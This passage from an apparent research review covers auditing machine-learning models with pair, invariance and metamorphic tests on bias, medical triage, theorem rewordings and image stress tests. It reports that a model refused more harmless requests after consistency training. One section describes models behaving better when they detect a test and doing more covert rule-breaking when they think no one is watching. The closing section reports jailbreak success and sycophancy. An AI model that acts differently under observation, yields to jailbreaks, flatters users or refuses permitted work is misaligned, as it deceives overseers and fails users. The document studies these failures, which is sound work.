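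Tests that look only at yes-or-no decisions can also miss differences in how a model describes people. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries and found that the facts stayed largely stable when the name on the résumé changed. The evaluative language shifted slightly, mostly in the extreme cases, so an average would barely show it.

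### When a different answer is justified

An edit can leave the correct answer to an exam question unchanged and still alter what the writer is communicating. Romanou and colleagues count an added persona or emotional phrase as harmless because the correct option stays the same. When Tran used a judge model to check whether such additions kept the meaning of the whole text, it often classified the message as changed. Both assessments are right, because the first concerns only the correct option and the second concerns the whole message. A user's statement that they are frightened shouldn't change a model's answer about the capital of France, but it may well change how a doctor ought to reply.

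Rewording can also shift emphasis. Someone who mentions a symptom first may be indicating that it worries them most, and shortening a message may remove a detail that only seemed redundant. The more open-ended the task, the fewer edits an auditor can assume are harmless.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used physicians as the oracle for medical advice. The researchers changed the patient's gender or removed it from the description, or made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Five models and ten physicians then decided whether the patient should manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

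On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewriting the cases in a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. To exclude edits that had changed the substance of the case, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis only on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. Averaged over the four edits, accuracy changed as follows.

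| | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' recommendations were stable here largely because the researchers selected cases for that stability. The models' figures are still informative, since the models changed recommendations that doctors saw no reason to change. However, a yes-or-no recommendation is a coarse check because, as Gourabathina and colleagues point out, it can stay the same even if the rewritten case is not clinically equivalent.

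### Whether stronger models are more stable

Some cues affect stronger models much less. Extra characters around a prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points, but lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by less than 2. In Golsefid's tests, irrelevant sentences and long detail caused GPT-4o mini to fail, but not o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The evidence on typos conflicts. They barely affected o4-mini on school maths, whereas word-level edits lowered every model's score in *Brittlebench* by at least 6 points. The difficulty of the questions may explain much of this difference. o4-mini solved 98% of its problems before any edits, so most were easy enough for it that a misspelling was unlikely to matter. A small change is more likely to cause an error on a question that a model can only just answer.

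Reasoning before answering does not reliably make models less sensitive to these changes. Three kinds of word-level edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. In the triage audit, reasoning increased the flip rate of four of the five models and made all five agree less with the urgency levels that hospital staff had assigned.

Newer models mostly no longer favour White and male applicants, as older ones did, but many now show the opposite bias. GPT-5.4 mini's neutral result comes from a bare prompt, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with such prompts until they added realistic detail. The newest model in Gao and colleagues' audit dates from April 2026, and most of the models in the other studies are older, so these results provide little evidence about the strongest models released since.

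### Signs of being tested

A model may also respond to signs that someone is evaluating it, such as an implausibly tidy scenario, an invented company name or a file labelled "grading". To measure this, an auditor prepares two versions of a task. One contains such signs and the other resembles ordinary use, while everything that should affect the decision stays the same. The auditor then compares how often the model does something unwanted, such as hiding a mistake from the user:

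$$\text{effect of the signs} = \text{rate in apparent use} - \text{rate in apparent test}.$$

A positive value means that the model behaves better when it appears to be under test. Recognizing a test is not a fault in itself, so the auditor has to show that the model's behaviour changes, rather than only ask whether it thinks it is being tested.

It is difficult to write a version with no signs of being a test, because the auditor can't know which details give a test away. Researchers have therefore also intervened on the models directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported that models' written reasoning often mentioned a possible test. Covert rule-breaking became less common when the researchers altered that reasoning so that the model took the situation for a test, and more common when they altered it so that the model did not.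 That year, Anthropic also reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing internal activity linked to recognizing tests made misaligned behaviour more frequent in some evaluations. Suppressing activity can also disturb a model in other ways, so auditors need a control that suppresses unrelated activity to the same degree.

This sensitivity weakens other test results because both inputs in a pair test usually come from the auditor. Let $t = 1$ mean that the input looks like a test and $t = 0$ that it looks like ordinary use. A pair test establishes whether

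$$f(x, t{=}1) = f(x', t{=}1),$$

but the auditor wants to know whether $f(x, t{=}0) = f(x', t{=}0)$. The first equation supports the second only if $t$ makes no difference to how the model treats the edited cue. Running more pairs doesn't help, since they all share the same value of $t$.

A hiring model could, for example, treat two names alike in a short questionnaire that resembles a bias test but differently when screening a recruiter's real applicants. Karvonen and Marks's results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the realistic prompts also gave the models more information and sometimes a stricter standard.

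A sign of testing can be a good reason to act differently. Deleting files in a disposable copy of a computer system does no harm, so a model that detects it is working in one may reasonably be less careful. But its behaviour there is poor evidence of how it would behave where its actions could do harm. The most direct remedy is to start from records of real use and change a single cue, provided the edit doesn't look artificial. More capable models may be better at detecting artificial edits.

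## What the audits catch that accuracy tests miss

The audits found many faults, but an accuracy test might have revealed some of them with less work. A model that changes its answer when someone rewords the question may be weak at the subject, and a low accuracy score would have shown that. A researcher can show that an audit adds information by using it to distinguish models with the same accuracy. The evidence would be stronger if the audit's results also predicted which models fail later, and did so more reliably than accuracy.

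Prediction matters because models can differ in ways that have no practical effect. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, networks differed widely in how recognizable their metamers were, but recognizability was almost unrelated to how well the networks classified distorted photographs.

### Correct answers that change after an edit

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, compared pair tests with labelled tests. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a text, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated sentiment, and named the relation between two things in a text. Most of the metamorphic relations require the answer to stay the same, but a few, such as adding a negation,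 require it to change.

The inputs came from labelled datasets, so Cho and colleagues also knew whether each original answer was correct. The table gives approximate shares of all test groups, each made up of an original input and its edited version. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair test passed** | 53% | 27% |
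| **Pair test failed** | 11% | 10% |

The 11% is a reason to audit, since checking the original answers against their labels would not have caught those cases. Pair tests alone are not enough either, as the 27% shows. The pair test flagged only 10 of every 37 wrong answers, because a model that gets a question wrong often gives the same wrong answer to the edited version.

The paper's introduction describes the first result differently, saying that pair testing "identifies 11% of failures missed by traditional testing". In the paper's table, the 11% is a share of all test groups, more than half of which contain no failure. Among groups where at least one of the two checks failed, the pair test alone caught 11 in 48, or about 23%.

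Some of these alarms are false. Cho and colleagues checked by hand three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62% of them to be real faults. (The paper gives the sample size as both 937 and 967.) Rare kinds of violation counted as much as common ones, so 62% is not an estimate for all violations and can't be multiplied by the 11% to get the rate of real faults that labels miss. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) report that the share of alarms that were false ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

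The most common cause was a bad edit, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". The software that compared answers also made mistakes. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I could correctly say "son" once and "successor" the next time, and the software counted this as a violation. The labels have the same problem because they accept only one relation. Inference between sentences is a cleaner task because it has only three possible answers. In that task, 13% of groups failed the pair test even though the original answer was correct, and 23% passed even though it was wrong.

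To check for randomness, Cho and colleagues ran the 99,099 failing groups nine more times. Of these groups, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern, which seems generous when almost four in ten groups failed in half of the runs or fewer. Repeating the runs also didn't separate real faults from false alarms, because a false alarm caused by a bad edit can recur too. Among the real faults, 21% recurred every time, compared with 23% of the false alarms.

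If an edit preserves the correct answer, the original label also applies to the edited input, so a developer could find the same errors by measuring accuracy on the edited inputs. In that case, the audit contributes the new inputs, which the labelled test lacked. Comparing the model's outputs on the original and edited inputs matters most when nobody has labels.

### Inconsistency that follows from accuracy

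A model that answers one question correctly and a similar one incorrectly may have no particular sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its errors on six rewordings of a question are independent. It gets all six right with probability

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53,$$

so it fails at least one rewording of 47% of the questions. A model that is right 96% of the time gets all six right for 78% of them. A difference of 6 points in accuracy has become a difference of 25 points in apparent consistency.

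Thomas and Thomas (2026) report this effect in *FormInv*. They took theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and had GPT-4o reword each one in up to eight ways, such as changing the notation, turning an inequality around, or replacing a term with its definition. Nine models then judged each statement true or false. In the first set of 50 theorems, DeepSeek V3 judged 96.4% of the statements correctly and got every wording right for 82% of the theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 86.0% of the statements correctly but got every wording right for only 50% of the theorems.

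Thomas and Thomas tested how much of that 32-point gap could come from differences in accuracy alone by randomly shuffling each model's correct and incorrect answers among all the statements, 10,000 times. Shuffling preserves a model's accuracy but breaks any connection between its answers to different wordings of the same theorem. The shuffled answers gave a gap of 40 points, so differences in accuracy were more than enough to produce the observed gap.

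The models were more consistent than the shuffled versions, by about 9 points on average. Their errors clustered, so a model that failed one wording of a theorem was more likely to fail another. This clustering is information about the models, but ranking them by how many items they answer consistently will still largely rank them by accuracy.

### Testing only what the model already gets right

Thomas and Thomas propose a measure that starts from correct answers, which they call the conditional inconsistency rate:

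$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\text{theorems right in the original wording but wrong in some rewording}}{\text{theorems right in the original wording}}.$$

The results exclude rewordings that appear to be faulty. To hold difficulty constant, the researchers also compared the models on the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed at least one rewording of 18 of these theorems (41.9%), and DeepSeek V3 failed at least one rewording of 2 (4.7%). A test using only the original wordings of these theorems would have given both models 100%.

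This is evidence that the audit separates models of equal accuracy, but only in a narrow sense. Over all the statements, Haiku was the least accurate of the nine models and DeepSeek V3 tied for first, so an ordinary test with varied wording would have ranked them in the same order as the audit. Across the models, the rank correlation between accuracy on the original wordings and the CIR was −0.57, so more accurate models tended to flip less. DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini really were equally accurate, at 96.4%, and in a later run their CIRs were 4.0% and 10.0%, with widely overlapping margins of error.

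Thomas and Thomas say that the measure rules out the compounding problem by construction, but it does so only for the original wording. A theorem counts as inconsistent if any one of about six rewordings fails, so small error rates still add up. If the errors were independent, a CIR of 41.9% would correspond to an error rate of about 9% per rewording, and 4.7% to about 1%. Haiku is clearly worse on either scale, but the 37-point gap is much smaller per rewording.

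A larger set of 103 theorems gave a similar ranking. Of the 84 that every model got right as originally worded, Haiku failed at least one rewording of 41.7% and DeepSeek V3 of 9.5%. The paper calls this set independent, although it contains the first 50 theorems. If the original 43 are among the 84 and kept their results, the rates on the 41 new theorems would be about 41% for Haiku and 15% for DeepSeek V3. Haiku's result held up well, but its rate would be about three times DeepSeek V3's on the new theorems, compared with nine times on the original 43.

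Random variation does not explain Haiku's result. Thomas and Thomas collected eight answers to each statement and counted a flip only if at most two of the eight were right. Haiku's flip rate was still 35.4%, compared with 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most other models fell between 8% and 18%, too close together to rank with 50 theorems. Thomas and Thomas state that Haiku's 95% interval does not overlap any other model's, but by their own figures Haiku's interval (22.9–50.0%) overlaps DeepSeek R1's (8.2–30.6%).

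Because all the theorems are true, a model that tends to reject statements with unfamiliar phrasing would also get a high CIR. Thomas and Thomas therefore wrote a false counterpart to each theorem, for instance by dropping a necessary condition, and reworded the counterparts too. Haiku's rate was 39.6% on the true statements and 14.6% on the false ones, and Sonnet's was 12.8% and 6.7%. A tendency to answer "false" to odd wording could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it, because Haiku also wrongly accepted reworded false statements more often than Sonnet did.

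Breaking the results down by type of rewording comes closer to distinguishing models of similar accuracy. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.2% and 93.2% overall. Sonnet failed 16.7% of the statements with a reversed inequality, such as "0 is less than or equal to the square root of x", and GPT-4o failed none. GPT-4o did worse when a definition replaced a term. But there were few statements of these types, and on the larger set Sonnet failed 2 of 24 reversed inequalities (8.3%).

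### Faulty rewordings and close rankings

Automatically generated rewordings can be wrong often enough to affect the results. In one family of rewordings, which changed connectives such as "if" and "exactly when", people found that 7 of the 15 they checked were incorrect. For example, GPT-4o reworded the theorem that a number that divides two others also divides their sum. It wrote that a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. Models that correctly answered "false" were marked wrong. Removing the faulty items cut the failure rate for this family from 22% to 11%.

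Thomas and Thomas look for such errors by comparing models, and they suspect a rewording if most models get the original right and the rewording wrong. They applied this check to MathCheck, a published benchmark of maths problems, using four models and 129 pairs of original and reworded problems. The check flagged four rewordings, and removing them changed the ranking. The table gives the share of pairs that each model answered correctly in both versions.

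| Model | All 129 pairs | Without the 4 flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% (1st) | 98.4% (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% (2nd) | 95.2% (4th) |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% (3rd) | 96.8% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (4th) | 96.0% (3rd) |

Before the removal, each model was only one pair ahead of the next, so a small change was enough to reorder them. The rule also puts any model that disagrees with the majority at a disadvantage. GPT-4o had given the expected answer to three of the four flagged rewordings and lost credit for all three.

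The four rewordings may not all have been faulty, either. One changed "0.5 hours" to "30 minutes", and all four models failed to convert the units. If the rest of the problem stayed the same, the models made a real mistake, and an audit should keep that item. We can't tell from agreement between models whether a question is bad or the models share a weakness. The check also missed four other doubtful rewordings that Thomas and Thomas found by reading 40 of the pairs themselves. One of these had changed "four times as old as" to "four times more than", but the models gave the expected answer anyway.

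### Models that differ only by chance

Two studies from 2020 come closer to comparing models of equal accuracy, though the models are now old. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which check for behaviour that an ordinary test does not cover. The table shows results for 50 copies of ResNet-50. The altered pictures are ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-C, distorted at its strongest setting. ObjectNet contains new photographs of objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

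| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

Two copies of a network that score about the same on the ordinary test can differ by 5 points on pixelated pictures. Copies with slightly higher ordinary accuracy were not reliably better on distorted pictures. A larger network with 86.2% accuracy showed the same pattern. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease also varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test.

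The team also trained 100 versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test. The stress tests included misspellings and sentence pairs whose shared words wrongly suggest that one follows from the other. For most of these tests, the rank correlation between accuracy on the stress test and accuracy on the main test was close to zero. The clearest exceptions were misspellings, at 0.40 and 0.43, and one test involving sentence length, at 0.33.

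In one experiment, a form of pair test, D'Amour and colleagues had models rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", then took the difference between the two ratings. They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the actual share of women in each. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models with the same architecture and training data. It was only weakly related to accuracy on the similarity task, so a model could score well without the stereotype.

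A stress test therefore describes one trained model, and someone who retrains it with a new seed has to test it again. The near-zero correlations between ordinary accuracy and stress-test results are less surprising than they look, because the copies' accuracies hardly differed and there was almost no variation to correlate with. On ImageNet, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. The experiments show that accuracy can't rank near-identical models by their stress-test performance, but they don't show how well it ranks models that differ more.

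Ribeiro and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between BERT and RoBERTa, a language model closely based on BERT. The two scored 91.1% and 91.3% at recognizing duplicate questions. Their failure rates on some of the CheckList tests were as follows.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the same name in both questions | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Adding a typo | 18.2% | 12.0% |
| Recognizing a paraphrase as a duplicate | 69.0% | 25.0% |
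| Distinguishing life "before becoming" something from life "after becoming" it | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Distinguishing "is" from "used to be" | 61.8% | 96.8% |

The first two are invariance tests, and the models' results on them barely differ. The last two are minimum functionality tests, which are simple cases with known labels. Each of those uses a sentence template, so a result of 100% against 0% may reflect a single sentence pattern. Even so, two models with nearly the same accuracy had very different faults, and neither was better on every test.

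An ordinary test can miss such a fault even when it includes relevant examples. On a film-review benchmark, BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences containing a negation. On template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. The film reviews probably contained other clues to the writer's opinion, so BERT could score well on them without handling the negation.

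### How much accuracy already predicts

There is good evidence that ordinary accuracy predicts more than these examples suggest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models on data like their training data and on data that differed from it, including new versions of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that did better on the familiar data generally did better on the unfamiliar data too, across different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The relation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for a collection of tissue images.

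These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. A network with 90% accuracy will usually beat one with 70% on new photographs, but a developer can't tell from ordinary accuracy which of 50 copies at 75.9% will handle pixelation best. Accuracy is therefore much more useful for choosing between very different models than between several runs of the same training recipe.

A strong correlation also doesn't mean the models are safe to use on new data. If every model lost 20 points on that data, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. The developer would still need to know about the loss, and an audit of specific changes could help find its cause.

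Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, scored each model's invariance by how closely its predictions for a picture and a rotated or greyscale copy agreed, and how confident those predictions were. Across models, this score had a strong linear relation with accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

That could mean that an invariance score mostly repeats what accuracy already shows. Some of the relation may come from the arithmetic described above, since two correct answers to the same question always agree. But Deng and colleagues also followed single models across different test sets and found that accuracy was higher on the sets where the model was more invariant. Their score needs no labels, so unlike an accuracy test, it could help a developer estimate how well a model will do on new data before it is labelled. A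 low score would be only a general warning, though, because rotation and colour removal don't test for a particular shortcut.

Accuracy may be least reliable as a guide in the cases that most need an audit. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the answer, can break the relation that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The relation can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. The same can happen when a simple shortcut overshadows the features that determine the answer. The loss from shortcuts can be large. The COVID-19 classifiers, for example, were almost perfect on their own datasets but much worse on others.

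Thomas and Thomas tested whether a model's inconsistency across rewordings predicted its scores on 60 formal logic questions from another benchmark. The correlation was 0.63, but it was practically the same (0.62) for 60 questions about general facts, so both probably reflect general ability. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation with the logic scores fell to 0.34 and was not statistically significant. With only nine models, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

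### Finding faults in a product that customers already use

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues took CheckList to the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier. The team already tested the product on public benchmarks and its own collections of difficult cases, and had fixed many faults that customers reported. A stronger test would follow audited models into use and compare their errors with those the audit and the accuracy test had predicted.

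In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 of them. About half of the 30 were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were invariance and directional tests. Some covered problems that Ribeiro and colleagues had not thought of in their own tests of the product, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good". The team found many faults it had not known about and planned to fix them in the next version.

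Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a controlled study with 18 people who had experience in language processing. They split the participants into three groups of six and gave each person two hours to test BERT on duplicate questions. The first group had no special help, the second had CheckList's list of capabilities to test, and the third had both that list and CheckList's tools for generating examples.

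| | No help | List of capabilities | List and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The participants judged for themselves how serious each fault was, but a person who had written none of the tests gave almost identical ratings overall. Most of the improvement came from the list of capabilities, which suggests that the unaided group's main problem was not knowing what to test. Everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests because time was short, so the experiment supports systematic testing in general and not invariance tests in particular. The Microsoft session included invariance tests, but the paper doesn't report how many faults those tests found or whether the faults had affected customers.

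## What a passed audit proves, and what repairs can break

Suppose a team repairs a model after an audit and reruns the tests, and the model now passes all 12,000 pairs. If many of the pairs repeat the same information, this is weaker evidence than passing 12,000 independent pairs would be. The repair may also have worked only for the changes the team tested, or made the model ignore changes that should affect its output.

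### Counting pairs and counting comparisons

Auditors often make several versions of one source input. For example, a photograph can be brightened, raised in contrast, shifted and blurred. Each edit can be on or off, which gives 16 versions and 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Interpolation Is Not Invariance*, point out that only 15 of these comparisons are independent. If versions A and B get the same score, and so do B and C, then A and C must match. So if the scores match exactly in 15 pairs that link all 16 versions, they must also match in the other 105. An audit of 12,000 pairs might therefore come from only 100 photographs and contain 1,500 independent comparisons.

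Scores seldom match exactly, and small differences can add up. Suppose an auditor arranges the 16 versions in a ring and compares only neighbours. If the score rises by 0.1 at each of the first eight steps and falls by 0.1 at each of the last eight, every tested pair differs by 0.1, but versions on opposite sides of the ring differ by up to 0.8.

Ahnouch and Elaachak give a limit on how large such hidden differences can be. Call the average squared difference in score the drift. Let $R_{\text{tested}}$ be the drift between tested pairs and $R_{\text{all}}$ the drift between two versions drawn at random from the whole set. Then

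$$R_{\text{all}} \le \frac{R_{\text{tested}}}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the spectral gap of the comparison graph, a network whose points are the versions and whose lines are the tested pairs. To picture the gap, imagine someone moving along these lines at random. With a large gap, they could soon be anywhere in the network. With a small gap, they stay near their starting point for a long time, and a large difference can build up between distant versions through many small steps.

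The table shows what a drift of 0.01 on the tested pairs implies for the whole set. In the cube design, the auditor compares each version with the four that differ from it by one edit. The last column shows how many source inputs an auditor can cover with 480 pairs.

| Comparisons for each source input | Pairs | Gap | Limit on drift over all versions | Source inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
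| Original against each single edit | 4 | 0 | none | 120 |
| Ring of 16 versions | 16 | 1 − cos(2π/16) ≈ 0.076 | 0.13 | 30 |
| Four-dimensional cube | 32 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 15 |
| Every pair | 120 | 16/15 | 0.009 | 4 |

The limit can't be tightened in general. In the ring example, the drift over all versions is 0.11, close to the maximum of 0.13. The first row has no limit because nobody has tested the edits together. A model could pass on brightened photographs and on blurred ones but fail on photographs that are both.

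These figures assume that 0.01 is the true drift over all possible source inputs, whereas an auditor has only an estimate from a sample. If the scores are probabilities, Ahnouch and Elaachak's 95% limit adds a margin that depends on the number of source inputs, $n$:

$$R_{\text{all}} \le \frac{R_{\text{tested}} + \sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}}{\eta}.$$

With 15 source inputs, the margin is 0.32 and the limit for the cube rises from 0.02 to 0.65. A limit of 0.65 is useless because the drift between random versions can't exceed 0.5 when scores lie between 0 and 1. With 3,000 source inputs, the limit is 0.065. Adding more pairs from the same 15 photographs would not reduce the margin.

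### Holding out whole source inputs

If a team repairs a model on some pairs and tests it on others chosen at random from the same pool, the test can be meaningless. If the repair makes A match B and B match C, the model will automatically pass a held-out test on A and C. Ahnouch and Elaachak prove that this happens whenever the held-out pair belongs to a closed loop of comparisons and the model matches exactly on every other pair in the loop. The team therefore has to set aside whole source inputs, with all their versions, before the repair begins.

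Forcing exact agreement on the tested pairs can also increase drift elsewhere. Ahnouch and Elaachak study repairs that adjust only a network's final linear layer. Suppose the edits can move the features entering that layer in $r$ independent directions, and the audit contains $s$ independent comparisons. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the best layer that passes every tested pair exactly has, on average,

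$$\frac{r-2}{r-s-2}$$

times the lowest drift that any layer of the same overall scale could achieve. With 256 directions and 31 comparisons, the ratio is 1.14. With 200 comparisons, it is 4.7. The formula applies when no such layer can ignore the edits completely and $s$ is at most $r-3$.

In a small experiment with real data, the researchers used a network that judged whether handwritten digits, in images of 8 by 8 pixels, were odd or even. They adjusted its final layer using 480 pairs from one of the four designs in the table. When they compared originals only with single edits and forced exact agreement, drift on new images fell to 0.00005, but accuracy fell from 96.4% to 49.6%, no better than chance. A gentler repair left 0.19 less drift with the cube design than with the single edits. To be used, a repair had to provide statistical assurance of lower drift and reduce accuracy by at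 most 0.6 percentage points. None met both requirements.

The count of 15 comparisons and the spectral-gap limit apply to any model that outputs a score. The results about repairs depend on the linear setting, and the edits in the experiment were mild. Ahnouch and Elaachak did not test language models.

### Learning each version separately

Developers usually repair unwanted sensitivity with data augmentation, adding edited copies of the training inputs with the original labels. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) asked whether augmentation makes a network invariant or only teaches it the right answer for each version (*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*). They trained small networks on handwritten digits in four orientations, leaving out 9 because it looks like an upside-down 6. All the networks were trained on augmented data. One type also had rotation invariance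 built into its structure, and another was penalized during training whenever rotation changed its class scores.

| Network | Accuracy | Change in class scores under rotation | Similarity of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

With 94% accuracy across orientations, the augmented network must give the same label to at least 88% of randomly chosen rotated pairs. Yet its class scores changed greatly, and its saliency maps suggest that it relied on different parts of a digit in each orientation. Saliency maps can mislead, but another experiment supports this interpretation. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, the augmented network's invariance broke down after a slight change, while the other two types of network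 stayed nearly invariant even with heavy blending. The experiment shows that a network can pass an audit on familiar images without having learned to ignore rotation in general. It doesn't show how quickly such a repair would fail in ordinary use, because real data rarely shift from digits to clothing.

The penalty produced a more durable invariance but lowered accuracy by 6 points. It lowered accuracy by 3 points in a similar experiment with shifted images. Moskalev and colleagues attribute the loss to a side effect of the penalty, which made the networks less sensitive to every kind of change in the input. They measured this drop in the trained networks, but they proved only that the penalty can't raise the maximum sensitivity of a simple linear network.

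A developer who tested only rotations would see an almost perfect result from the penalized network and miss what it had lost. The retrained X-ray model in RoentMod had a different side effect: it treated one disease as evidence against another.

### Digits that changed under a robust model

Research on adversarial examples gave an early warning about such repairs, after developers had trained classifiers to keep the same label under any sufficiently small change to the pixels. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) described a classifier that largely meets this requirement by first turning every pixel black or white. Most small changes then have no effect, but a 1 and a 4 that look clearly different to people can become the same image.

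The same group expanded the work in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits as follows.

1. They took a test image, such as an 8.
2. They rotated and shifted training images of other digits to find the one closest to it.
3. They moved the test image towards that digit, either by changing as few pixels as possible or by changing every pixel by no more than a fixed amount.

Forty people then labelled the altered digits along with unaltered ones. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 images in which only a few pixels had changed (typically 25 out of 784). When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, they agreed on a new label for 21 of 100 images, and for 37 when the limit was 0.4. Editing by hand worked better, giving 88% of the digits a new label with the 0.4 limit.

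The table shows how often three classifiers' predictions matched the new labels on images that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS is another model designed to resist small changes.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | Each pixel by up to 0.3 | Each pixel by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

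The percentages rest on few images, especially in the 0.3 column. The adversarially trained classifier was also never meant to resist few-pixel changes or changes of 0.4. Even so, every defended model in the study did worse than the undefended one, and training against larger changes made this fault worse.

A mathematical proof guaranteed that one model would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited digits, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but some changes within the limit turn one digit into another, and keeping the original label is then a mistake.

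Later results on photographs are mixed. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize, which suggests less excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues had already discussed a similar finding. They argued that it was compatible with theirs because it concerned a network's internal features, while they had studied its final label under limited changes. They chose handwritten digits because no other image task had models that resisted large changes, and they expected the same trade-off in photographs once such models existed.

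They also tried rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. This brought the models closer to people's labels, but models trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues proposed an alternative loss that targets excessive invariance directly.

### Training language models to ignore a cue

Consistency training is a repair for language models that resembles a pair test. Developers take a plain prompt and a version with an irrelevant cue, such as "I believe the answer is B", and train the model to respond to both in the same way. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms. One trains the model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it did to the plain prompt. The other trains the model's internal activations to match on the text that the two prompts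 share.

They tested both on sycophancy (adopting a user's opinion even when it is wrong) and jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse). The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was trained separately for each problem.

| Test | Before | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
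| Accuracy without a suggestion (MMLU) | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Matching answers almost eliminated the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that merely looked harmful. This is excessive invariance, because the model should respond differently to harmless and harmful requests. The two sets of harmless requests are small (86 and 105 prompts), and only the drop in requests answered on WildJailbreak is clearly larger than chance. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the refusals. They also note that milder settings have smaller side effects, though they describe the effect on instruction-following as small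 in one place and substantial in another.

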